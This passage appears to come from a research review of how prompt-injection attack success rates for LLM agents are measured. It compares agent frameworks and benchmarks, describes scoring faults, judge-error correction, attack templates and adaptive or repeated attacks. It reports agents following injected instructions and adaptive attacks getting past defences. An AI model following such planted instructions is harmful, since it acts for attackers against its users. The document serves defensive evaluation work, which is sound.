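The framework averages also provide little evidence about the most resistant models. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 account for only 20 of the 2,113 successful attacks across all set-ups, and Fable 5 for just two, in 465 scored trials. With 45 trials, a reduction from a baseline that low would not be measurable. A framework that made these models less resistant would barely change the pooled average unless the effect was large.

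### Comparisons between frameworks

Other studies run the same model in several frameworks but not in a bare loop. They too find large effects on individual models, often in opposite directions.

*AgentCanary* ran eight open-weight models in OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. The average security scores were almost identical, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100, where higher is safer. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 15 points lower in Hermes than in OpenClaw (43.8 against 59.0), while GLM-5 scored 9 points higher (71.7 against 62.3).

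For most attack types, preventing harm accounts for 60% of the score, recognising the attack for 20% and completing the user's task for 20%, so these points don't translate directly into attack success rates. Some of the points that DeepSeek lost in Hermes may reflect tasks that strict tool permissions kept it from finishing, rather than successful attacks.

The same study compared OpenClaw with no defence to OpenClaw with each of three defences. Across five models, the average rate of unsafe outcomes was 50.0% without a defence, 46.4% with ClawKeeper, 50.5% with SecureClaw and 45.8% with Shield. Shield, the best of them, reduced the rate by only 8% in relative terms.

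This comparison isolates the effect of each defence, but the choice of framework can matter more. With GLM-5, the best defence raised OpenClaw's overall score by 2.5 points, from 61.6 to 64.1. Moving GLM-5 from OpenClaw to Hermes, with no defence on either, raised the score by 9.4 points, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of attacks. A developer could correctly report a gain from adding ClawKeeper to OpenClaw and still have a less secure agent than Hermes with no defence.

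Shield's results with GLM-5 also show that a gain can depend on the attack. When the injection was hidden in otherwise useful content, Shield cut unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0%, a 47% reduction, but task completion fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. When the user gave the harmful instruction directly, unsafe outcomes rose from 30.4% to 43.5%. Across all attacks, GLM-5 was slightly less safe with Shield than without it.

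*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a different attack, in which agents were given harmful jobs split into steps that each looked routine. A second model judged whether the full run was harmful. Six models ran in both OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | −46.5 |
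| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 57.8% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.1% | 20.4% | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.0% | 65.6% | +2.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% | +12.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% | +28.3 |
| Average | 57.2% | 54.9% | −2.2 |

Feng and colleagues write that attack success rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but their figures show this for only three of the six models. The average difference is small because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel.

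A gain measured on one model may not apply to its successor. With Kimi-K2, Claude Code's rate is 65% lower than OpenClaw's, but with Kimi-K2.5 it is 57% higher. The low rate for Kimi-K2 in Claude Code could mean that the model refused more often there or that it struggled to use Claude Code's tools.

### How much a single model can show

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested eight combinations of model and framework on 3,876 attack tasks in simulated services such as Gmail and PayPal. Their judges checked the state of the service afterwards, for example whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. Only GPT-5.2 ran in two frameworks, so only its results can be used to compare frameworks with the model held fixed.

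With GPT-5.2, injected attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in the OpenAI Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw, a relative reduction of 24%. The success rate of attacks by the user fell from 58.8% to 38.6%, a relative reduction of 34%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 80.5% to 78.5%, so the reductions didn't come from OpenClaw doing less work.

The researchers suggest that part of the difference comes from how frameworks run tool calls. The OpenAI Agents SDK tends to send several calls in one batch, and agents using it often carried out a harmful action before refusing. OpenClaw runs calls one at a time, which gives the model a chance to stop after seeing each result. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the order of calls.

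Chen and colleagues conclude that framework design plays a dominant role in the security of most of the agents they tested, but their evidence is weak. In their other comparisons between frameworks, they also changed the model. They ran Claude Code only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's ADK framework only with Gemini 3 Pro. Injected attacks succeeded most often against ADK, at 55.7%, but the results can't show how much of this was due to ADK.

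Changing the model within OpenClaw affected attack success more than changing the framework did for GPT-5.2. Injected attacks in OpenClaw succeeded 17.7% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 41.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference of 24 points. Moving GPT-5.2 from the OpenAI Agents SDK to OpenClaw changed the success rate by 11 points.

The benefit of OpenClaw also varied between types of work. For GPT-5.2, injected attacks fell from 63.1% to 26.1% in office workflows, but only from 66.2% to 65.0% in legal tasks. In medical tasks, they rose from 47.2% to 48.2%.

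The comparison may also favour OpenClaw because the researchers developed the attacks against a surrogate agent, such as GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK. Attacks tuned to one framework may work less well in another, even if both are equally secure against an attacker who adapts to each one.

### Rankings and protection

Of these four studies, only one includes a row without a framework.

| Study | Frameworks | Models tested in more than one set-up | No-framework row |
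|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 11 | 18 | Yes, the raw API in a small tool loop |
| *AgentCanary* | 3 | 8 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | 3 | 6 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 | 1 | No |

The other three can rank frameworks for a given model, but they can't show that any framework makes the model safer than a bare loop does. If injected attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 60% of the time in a bare loop, OpenClaw would reduce successful attacks by 41% in relative terms and the OpenAI Agents SDK would reduce them by 22%. If the bare loop's rate were 40%, OpenClaw would reduce them by 11% and the SDK would increase them by 17%. If it were 30%, both would increase them. OpenClaw ranks above the SDK in every case.

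A developer without a bare loop might use an ordinary framework as a stand-in. Shaikh and Montaruli's results can be used to test this because the true baseline is known. Eight of their eleven frameworks came within two points of the raw API. For a filter with an attack success rate of 10%, using these eight as baselines would give relative reductions of 57% to 62%, close to the 60% from the raw API.

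The other three baselines would be misleading. Using smolagents would give a reduction of 71%, using Pydantic AI would give 40%, and using AG2 would make the filter appear to have more than doubled successful attacks. A developer couldn't tell this from the label "framework without defences" and would need to look at failed runs to see whether the model had resisted the attack or the software had stopped it.

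This approach also works better for an average over many models than for just one, as the large gap for Llama 4 Maverick suggests. Most of the eleven frameworks are libraries that pass tool descriptions to the model almost unchanged, but Claude Code and OpenClaw are finished agents with their own prompts and permission rules, so they could differ more from a bare loop.

Measuring the model without a framework would often be simpler than finding a good substitute for that measurement. The test environments behind *AgentCanary* and the platform from Chen and colleagues can both accept new agents without changes to the tasks or scoring. A minimal tool loop could be added this way, provided it was tested with the same tools, attacks and run-length limits as the other agents.

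## How faults in scoring and test setup change the baseline

A developer can measure the baseline by running the model without a framework, but the result can still be wrong. The test may count attacks it never delivered or score ordinary work as a successful attack, and the resulting figures often look plausible.

Shaw audited one prompt-injection benchmark and found four defects. The benchmark failed to deliver most of its attacks, scored success by tool name, counted unrelated failures against defences and kept no record of its runs.

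### Attacks that never reached the agent

Each attack in the benchmark came with a short description of where to plant its text. The test software planted the text only if this description matched one of four phrases written into the code. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning. Of the 43 attack texts, 39 never reached the agent, but the benchmark counted all 43 runs as attack trials.

On its own, a failure to deliver some injections to the model lowers the baseline. If a model followed half of the injections it read, but the test software delivered only 4 of 43, the measured attack success rate would be about 5%. A filter tested with the same software could still show the right relative reduction if those four attacks were typical. But its measured absolute gain would be less than a tenth of the true one, and all the evidence would come from four attacks.

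The error in this benchmark could also be in the opposite direction, because the default content contained its own planted instruction. As a result, most runs repeated one crude attack instead of the varied attacks the benchmark described.

Shaw's replacement harness gives each payload an exact address, such as a file path or a database column, and stops if the address doesn't exist. It also rejects a payload in a file that the user's task would never lead the agent to open.

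### Success scored by tool name

The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of the values the agent passed to the tool. For example, a user might ask an email agent to summarise a report and send the summary to a manager, while an attacker has planted an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. Both tasks use the email tool, so the benchmark would count the agent as compromised even if it ignored the planted instruction and emailed the manager.

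Shaw measured the size of this error by scoring the same saved runs twice. By tool name, attacks succeeded in 21.7% of 258 runs. When the scorer also checked the arguments, the rate was 1.2%, or 3 runs. In the other 53 runs counted as successes, the agent had used the tool without doing what the attacker wanted. (The 258 runs combine two models, with and without defences, so neither rate is a baseline for a particular model.)

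The effect on a claimed gain depends on whether the defence blocks ordinary tool calls. If it doesn't, the false successes appear in both conditions and make the gain look smaller. A true fall from 20% to 5% is a 75% reduction, but adding 20 points of false successes to each rate makes it a fall from 40% to 25%, which is a 38% reduction. If the defence does block ordinary calls, it also removes false successes, which are then counted as prevented attacks. A defence that stopped no attacks but blocked half of those 53 harmless runs would lower the reported rate from 21.7% to about 11%, an apparent reduction of almost half.

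Even when a scorer checks arguments, its developers must decide how far an attack has to get to count as a success. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records both whether an agent engages with planted content and whether it has met the attacker's goal by the end of the run. For malicious pop-ups, agents engaged in 52.4% of runs but completed the attack in 17.1%. If a filter lowers the completion rate to 10%, the relative reduction is 42%. A developer who mistakenly used the engagement rate as the baseline would report 81%.

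### False rejections without a defence

Benchmarks also report a false-rejection rate, the share of legitimate requests that a defence wrongly blocks. The audited benchmark inferred this rate from ordinary tasks that failed. All its tasks shared one small set of emails and files and a single database table, so some tasks needed files that didn't exist. These tasks failed with a "file not found" error, and the benchmark counted the failures as false rejections. The benchmark also reported a 100% false-rejection rate for Gemma 4 12B, which an earlier report attributed to the model being unable to use tools. But in Shaw's harness, the same model made valid tool calls on all ten simple test tasks.

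A developer can detect this kind of fault by checking the undefended run. Without a defence, nothing can wrongly reject a request, so the false-rejection rate should be zero. Any higher rate means the test is counting something other than false rejections. The audited benchmark reported a high rate for its undefended baseline, which should have been a warning.

Shaw's corrected results don't pass this check either. Without a defence, the false-rejection rate was 7.7% for gpt-5.6-terra (4 of 52 tasks) and 8.3% for Llama 3.1 8B (1 of 12). This is probably because the new harness counts a rejection whenever the agent doesn't use every tool on a required list. An agent that makes a mistake, or finds a shorter way to do the task, would therefore count as blocked. The harness also checks only the names of these tools, the same shortcut that Shaw criticises in attack scoring. False rejections in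 a run without a defence can't be caused by one, although Shaw attributes the whole rate to the defence when a model can use tools.

The undefended rate makes more sense as the agent's ordinary failure rate, against which each defence can be compared. The defence that uses a second model to review tool calls had a false-rejection rate of 11.5%, 3.8 points above the undefended rate. The other two were at 5.8%, slightly below it. These differences amount to one or two tasks in 52, so they are weak evidence of how often any of the defences blocks legitimate work.

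### The correction for Llama 3.1 8B

The largest correction in the audit is to Llama 3.1 8B. In the original benchmark, 27 of 43 attacks on it succeeded (62.8%). In Shaw's harness, none of 43 attacks succeeded. Llama was able to act, since it opened the planted content in 41 of the 43 runs and completed the ordinary part of the task in 72% of them.

For a framework with an attack success rate of 10%, the old baseline would give a relative reduction of 84%, but the corrected baseline leaves no attack success to reduce.

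Shaw claims only that the reported vulnerability disappears in a valid test, and says explicitly that this doesn't prove Llama is safe. The new test changed the attacks as well as the scoring. The old benchmark mostly repeated one crude payload, while the new one uses subtler instructions that take several steps to carry out. A model that ignores those might still follow a cruder instruction, or one that an attacker had refined to work on that model.

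Llama may therefore have been hijacked in some of the original 27 runs, but nobody can find out how many because the benchmark saved only overall percentages, with no record of tool calls, arguments or final answers. This fourth defect also hid the other three, which Shaw found by comparing the source code with the data. If the runs had been saved, they could have been rescored by arguments, but the undelivered attacks would still have needed new runs. The published statistics have a related problem, because they rely on counts reconstructed from rounded percentages.

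The audit is one author's work on one benchmark, which the paper doesn't name, so it shows how large these errors can be but not how common they are. The replacement harness has only five tools, and Shaw is withholding the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper appears. Shaw suggests checking other published benchmarks for the same four defects.

### Faults in two widely used benchmarks

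In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had already found comparable problems in Agent Security Bench, the source of two of the borrowed baselines discussed earlier. In that benchmark, the agent splits each task into two parts and chooses tools for each. The benchmark then adds an attacker's tool to each selection, even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack.

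When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attackers' tools, the attack success rate for undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. A filter with a 10% attack success rate would appear to reduce successful attacks by 86% relative to the first baseline but slightly increase them relative to the second.

They also found faults in *AgentDojo* that affect task success. Some of its injections replace information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill the user wants to pay, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. One check requires a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent fails if it sends the right message and one more. Fixing problems like these raised GPT-4o's task success under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, with no change to the model. Tasks that no agent can complete also make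 it harder to see how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

The team was also promoting its own defence, which still let 16.3% of attacks succeed on the original Agent Security Bench. The team attributes these successes to attackers' tools that do nothing harmful but are still counted as successful attacks. That explanation makes the defence look better, but Shaw independently measured the same scoring fault.

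### Models that cannot act

In Shaw's test of simple tool use, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. A model that can't call tools resists every attack, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. The problem is milder in weak models that can use tools. *AgentDojo* found that they often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after an injection has redirected them.

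A framework that repairs badly formed tool calls might raise a model's attack success rate from 0% to 20%. It would then appear to have made the model less secure, even though the model was just as likely to attempt the attacker's task without it. A framework that breaks tool calls lowers the rate and makes the model appear more secure, as happened with AG2.

A capability check on harmless tasks can identify models that can't act at all. For models that sometimes fail, some researchers remove the failures from the calculation.

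### Rates that leave out failed tasks

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, tested agents that operate Android phones. Most of its 110 cases use deceptive pop-ups or text messages that appear while the agent is working. A model judge labels a run a benign failure if the agent neither completed the task nor fell for the attack. The benchmark then leaves these runs out of its main measure:

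vulnerability rate = (full + partial attack successes) / (all cases − benign failures)

GPT-5 had 12 full or partial successes and 37 benign failures, so its vulnerability rate was 12/73, or 16%. Its attack success rate over all 110 cases was 11%. (Both figures count partial successes, such as leaking some of the data that the attacker wanted.)

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same change. The table shows two models moved from one phone-agent framework, Mobile-Agent-v2, to another, AppAgent, and a third model with explicit reasoning switched on. Relative changes are in brackets.

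| Change | Benign failures | Attack success, all 110 cases | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, moved to AppAgent | 28 → 38 | 40.9% → 32.7% (−20%) | 54.9% → 50.0% (−9%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, moved to AppAgent | 40 → 32 | 26.4% → 37.3% (+41%) | 41.4% → 52.6% (+27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 20 → 35 | 32.7% → 27.3% (−17%) | 40.0% → 40.0% (0%) |

With reasoning on, Gemini had fewer successful attacks but also failed more tasks for other reasons. The vulnerability rate didn't change, which supports the benchmark's conclusion that Gemini became less capable rather than more secure.

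The two vulnerability rates cover different cases, 90 without reasoning and 75 with it. Leaving out the additional cases Gemini couldn't handle with reasoning hides a real improvement if the attack would have failed on most of them, but the improvement might not exist if the attack would have succeeded. If Gemini had handled every case, its attack success rate could have been anywhere from 33% to 51% without reasoning and from 27% to 59% with it. The published totals therefore don't show which version is more secure.

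The formula can also give a vulnerability rate higher than the attack success rate both for tasks the agent can handle and for tasks it can't. Suppose an agent can handle 50 of 100 tasks, and attacks succeed on 20 of those 50 and on 10 of the other 50. The remaining 40 tasks that it can't handle count as benign failures and are excluded, so the vulnerability rate is 30/60, or 50%. But attacks succeed on only 40% of the tasks the agent can handle and 20% of the rest. The rate is inflated because a task the agent can't handle stays in the calculation only if the attack succeeds.

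A developer can avoid both problems by first running every task without an attack, with and without the framework, and then comparing the two rates only on tasks that the agent completed in both conditions. This comparison leaves out tasks that only one version can do, so the developer should also report the rate over all tasks.

### Whether the model declined or the framework blocked it

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (October 2026) records everything that passes between the model and the framework, so that it can sort outcomes by the layer responsible. It ran each of three attacks 20 times against each of 15 combinations of framework and model, and sorted the 900 runs into four classes.

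| Class | Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model did nothing malicious | 451 (50.1%) |
| B | The model began the attack, then stopped | 124 (13.8%) |
| C | The model carried out the attack, but the framework blocked it | 82 (9.1%) |
| D | The attack succeeded | 243 (27.0%) |

If the frameworks had blocked nothing, the attack success rate could have been as high as 36.1%, the sum of classes C and D. Blocking therefore removed at most a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The split between blocked and successful attacks can be much more uneven for a single model. One attack on Kimi K2.7 Code succeeded in every Claude Code run and in no OpenClaw run. The model had gone along with the attack at least partly in every OpenClaw run, so the zero success rate there doesn't show that the model was resistant.

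A framework also affects whether the model declines an attack, so the 36.1% isn't a no-framework baseline. When a message comes from another agent, Hermes adds a warning that the sender is untrusted. Models running in Hermes did nothing malicious in 69% of runs, compared with 35% in OpenClaw and 46% in Claude Code. The study tested the warning on a model that had declined one attack in all 20 runs in Hermes. With more neutral wording, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. A refusal that appears to come from the model can therefore depend on text the framework added.

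Class A also doesn't distinguish inability from refusal. A model that misunderstood the malicious request, or couldn't work out how to carry it out, would probably count as having refused. The share of runs in class A, which the study calls the "semantic refusal rate", may therefore overstate how often weak models recognise an attack.

An AI agent classified each run twice. The two verdicts agreed in 806 of the 900 runs, and people decided the other 94. Because the agent can make the same mistake twice, the study also compared its verdicts with human labels on 90 runs, where its accuracy was about 94%.

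### Correcting for a judge's errors

Two figures describe how accurately a judge scores attacks. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. If the true attack success rate is p, the judge will on average report

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

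p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 gives attack success rates of 30% without a framework and 17% with it. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers these rates to 20% and 2.7%, which raises the relative reduction from 43% to 87%.

Most of the gain was hidden because the judge marks 15% of failed attacks as successful. Even a framework that stopped every attack would have a reported attack success rate of 15%, so no framework could appear to cut a reported baseline of 30% by more than half. If the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same in both conditions, it can make a real gain look smaller but not larger. Faults in a test can therefore understate a gain as well as exaggerate it.

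The baseline alone can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 60%.

The correction needs good estimates of the judge's errors, which come from comparing its verdicts with human labels. Sensitivity cancels out of the relative reduction, but specificity has a large effect when few attacks succeed. If the specificity estimate of 0.85 came from 100 failed attacks, its 95% interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.91. The corrected reduction could be anywhere from a little over 60% to 100%, without counting sampling error in the two reported rates.

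The formula also can't correct a poor definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a judge from the criterion it stands in for. Compared with the correct criterion, Shaw's tool-name scorer is a judge with perfect sensitivity and 79% specificity, and the formula corrects its rate from 21.7% to 1.2%. But if people had also labelled the runs by tool name, they would have agreed with the scorer every time, and the corrected rate would still be 21.7%.

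A developer might label only the undefended runs and use the resulting error rates for both conditions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against this kind of shortcut. When he compared two models' answers to biology questions, using the same correction for both gave an apparently confident result in favour of the wrong model, because the judge assessed one model's answers much more accurately than the other's.

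A framework could cause the same problem by changing what the judge reads. For example, it might add notices about blocked calls that make failed attacks easier to recognise. Suppose specificity is 0.95 for the defended runs and 0.85 for the undefended ones. The reported 17% then corresponds to a true rate of 14%, and the true reduction is 29%. The shared correction gives 87%, which is further from 29% than the uncorrected 43% is, so the developer needs human labels for runs from both conditions.

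## How the choice of attacks changes the baseline

A test measures resistance only to the attacks it contains, even when it delivers every attack and scores it correctly. The baseline b(A) and the framework's rate f(A) are both averages over an attack set A. The relative reduction is 1 − f(A)/b(A), and changing the set can change the two rates by very different amounts.

Suppose a developer tests the email assistant's filter on a fixed set of published attacks. The attacks succeed 10% of the time without the filter and 2% of the time with it, a relative reduction of 80%. A security team then adapts the attacks, which now succeed 60% of the time without the filter and 50% with it, a relative reduction of only 17%. The absolute reduction is similar in both tests, at 8 and 10 percentage points.

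Mixing the two tests gives absurd results. If the baseline came from the adapted attacks and the filter's rate from the fixed set, the filter would appear to cut successful attacks by 97%. With the sources swapped, it would appear to make them five times as common. Any baseline borrowed from a different attack set carries this risk.

### The wording around an injection

Benchmarks often build their attacks from templates, standard wordings placed around the attacker's instruction. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-4o with and without a range of defences on three prompt-injection benchmarks. One defence was LlamaFirewall, in which a second model checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's task. The table shows its results on *AgentDojo* with four templates.

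| Template | GPT-4o, undefended | With LlamaFirewall | Absolute gain (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TODO | 3.66% | 0.84% | 2.8 | 77% |
| Ignore | 5.41% | 1.05% | 4.4 | 81% |
| InjecAgent | 5.72% | 0.74% | 5.0 | 87% |
| Important | 47.69% | 4.32% | 43.4 | 91% |

The baseline is 44 points higher with the last template than with the first, while the rate with LlamaFirewall is 3.5 points higher. The absolute gain therefore varies between templates almost entirely because the baseline does. The relative reduction varies less because the rate with LlamaFirewall, though always low, is also five times higher with the last template.

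Ji and colleagues conclude that undefended models are highly sensitive to the template while defended systems vary little, which fits GPT-4o on *AgentDojo* but isn't a general rule. On Agent Security Bench, the rates across five templates ranged from 24.5% to 35.3% without a defense and from 6.0% to 18.3% with LlamaFirewall. The relative reduction there ranged from 45% to 76%, mainly because the defended rate changed. The undefended rate for Llama 3.1 8B on *AgentDojo* also varied little, from 2.9% to 7.8%.

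The *AgentDojo* comparison may not be fully matched either. GPT-4o's four rates correspond to whole numbers of successes in 629 cases, which is the benchmark's size according to the paper. LlamaFirewall's rates fit 949 cases but not 629, so the two conditions may have run on different versions of the benchmark.

Some newer models are just as sensitive to the choice of template. *AgentCanary* used three of the same templates on 181 tasks in which the injection was placed among ordinary content. Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an unsafe-outcome rate of 0.6% with the Ignore template, but with the Important template Qwen's rate was 24.9% and Claude's was zero. A developer who tested only with the Ignore template would have concluded that the two models were equally resistant and that a defence had very little room to improve either.

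### New attacks on the same model

Fixed attacks can understate a baseline, as CAISI showed in January 2025 when it published tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in *AgentDojo* succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks were developed on a random subset of office tasks, and their success rate was measured on held-out tasks. Using separate tasks matters because an attack can be fitted to the tasks used to develop it and fail on others. The attacks also worked in *AgentDojo*'s three other environments, which cover travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

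CAISI did not test a defence, so these figures show a change only in the baseline, b. If the framework's rate is 10%, a baseline of 11% gives a relative reduction of 9%, and a baseline of 81% gives 88%. The 88% figure would be valid only if the framework's rate stayed at 10% under the new attacks, which a developer would have to measure.

The gap between fixed and adapted attacks persists in tests of models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks. When an automated attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 30.7% to 95.4%.

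The fixed attacks also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate with the original injections, at 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. With adapted attacks, GPT-5.5's rate was 65.2%, more than twice Sonnet's 30.7%. Kimi K2 went from 0.6%, one of the lowest rates, to 95.4%, the highest.

Success rates also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks that aimed only to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 40.6% of the time, while those that aimed to change something in the application succeeded 7.9% of the time. An attack set with a larger share of answer-changing goals would give the same agent a higher baseline.

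### Attacks that evolve during the test

*AgentCanary* compared fixed and evolving attacks on twelve models in its reference framework, OpenClaw. The attacks were harmful requests from the user rather than injections in a document. In the evolving version, a second model revised each request in response to the agent's behaviour but kept its harmful goal. The set had 46 tasks, so each task is worth about 2.2 percentage points.

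| Model | Unsafe outcomes, fixed | Unsafe outcomes, evolving | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.9% | 50.0% | +12 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28.3% | 54.3% | +12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.7% | 39.1% | +8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.0% | 67.4% | +8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 39.1% | 52.2% | +6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.0% | 45.7% | +4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.3% | 43.5% | +1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 30.4% | 28.3% | −1 |
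| Qwen3.5-122B | 43.5% | 41.3% | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 19.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6% | 19.6% | −6 |

The average rate rose from 35% to 42%, much less than in CAISI's test, and four models did better against the evolving attacks. Many of these changes could be due to chance. By McNemar's test, a net change of fewer than six tasks can't be statistically significant, so only five of the increases and one of the decreases might be significant.

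The paper suggests that repeated revision made some agents more cautious. That may be true of the Claude models, but their lower attack success rates don't mean the models are safer against an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker could go back to the original request whenever the revised one failed. If an attack counted as successful when either version worked, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate would be at least 32.6%.

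*AgentCanary* tested its three add-on defences only against the fixed version of these requests. With ClawKeeper, Qwen3.5-35B had an unsafe-outcome rate of 30.4%, a 22% reduction from the fixed baseline. Using the evolving baseline instead would make the reduction 42%, but nobody has measured ClawKeeper's rate under the evolving attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send more. CAISI repeated its attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

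If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The measured 80% is lower because the tasks differed widely in difficulty, and repetition helps little on a task where attempts almost never succeed.

Repeating an attack usually shrinks the filter's relative reduction in attack success. Suppose each attack succeeds 10% of the time without the filter and 2% with it, and attempts are independent. After 25 attempts, the chances of at least one success are 93% and 40%, so the reduction falls from 80% to 57%. After 100 attempts, it is 13%. But if an attack always has the same outcome on a given task, the reduction stays at 80%. Results from single attempts aren't enough to tell which case applies.

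The number of attempts matters even for the most resistant models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget, so its baseline attack success rate is either 13% or 34%. If the rate with a filter were 10%, that would be a 23% reduction from the lower baseline and a 71% reduction from the higher one. The developer therefore has to give the attacker the same budget with and without the filter.

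Published tables sometimes mix different numbers of attempts. *PISmith* (2026), a study of automated attacks on defended models, gives one-attempt success rates for fixed attacks but also gives ten-attempt rates for attacks that a model learned through training. Against one defended model, a learned attack called RL-Hammer succeeded 48% of the time in one attempt and 70% within ten. Only the 48% rate is comparable with the rates for fixed attacks, because those also come from one attempt.

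In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections had one attempt and the adapted ones had up to 64, so the results also combine the effects of adaptation and repetition. The formula for independent attempts can partly separate the two. It assumes that all tasks are equally vulnerable, which is when repetition helps most for a given average rate, so it gives an upper limit on what repetition alone could achieve. For Kimi K2 that limit is about 32%, far below the measured 95.4%, so adaptation must explain most of the increase. For Sonnet 5 the limit is 73%, well above the measured 30.7%, so repetition alone could explain the increase.

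A short test can also hide a difference between defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, while a filter that checked the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A 200-round test would have made those defences and the filter look about equally good.

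### Which system the attacks are tuned against

Attackers tune an attack by trying versions of it on a system and keeping those that work. If they tune only on the undefended model, b rises, but the framework's rate may rise much less. A framework changes what the model reads, if only by adding its own prompts, and this can disrupt an attack that depends on small details. The framework then appears protective even if attackers could overcome it with a little more work.

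The hypothetical filter shows how large the effect could be. This table repeats the rates for fixed and separately tuned attacks from the start of the section and adds two rows of invented rates for attacks tuned on one system and run on both.

| Attack set | Without filter | With filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Tuned on the undefended model | 60% | 10% | 83% |
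| Tuned on the filtered agent | 30% | 50% | −67% |
| Tuned separately on each | 60% | 50% | 17% |

Tuning attacks on the undefended model makes the test look demanding, since the baseline is 60%, but none of the attacks were designed to get past the filter. Tuning them only on the filtered agent creates the opposite bias and can make a useful filter look harmful.

Running the same attacks with and without the filter measures how the filter affects those particular attacks. Tuning attacks separately for each condition measures how much the filter reduces the success of an attacker who knows which system they face and has a given budget. A company deciding whether to deploy the filter probably cares more about the result from separately tuned attacks, while an engineer checking whether a change to the filter has broken anything needs the result from the shared set.

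Many studies of adaptive attacks report success rates only for defended agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that fixed attacks had low success rates against several defences, but adapted attacks had rates of up to 50.0%. A rate of 50% would be a substantial improvement if the undefended baseline were 95%, but no improvement if it were also 50%. Because the study reports the most successful attack on each defence, a fair baseline would also be the highest rate among the same number of attacks on the undefended agent.

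Ji and colleagues also adapted attacks to particular defences but didn't run them on undefended GPT-4o. The attack success rate with LlamaFirewall rose from 0.84% to 3.37%. The relative reduction would fall from 77% to 8% if GPT-4o's undefended rate had stayed at 3.66%, but would still be 77% if that rate had also risen fourfold. The scoring also changed, from checking the environment's final state to using a model's judgement, so the attacks may not account for the whole increase.

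### The case for fixed attacks

The result of an adaptive test depends on how good the attacker is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. The adapted attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one. According to the paper, this may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. If two teams each tune their own attacks, the team with the better attackers will report a smaller gain for the same framework.

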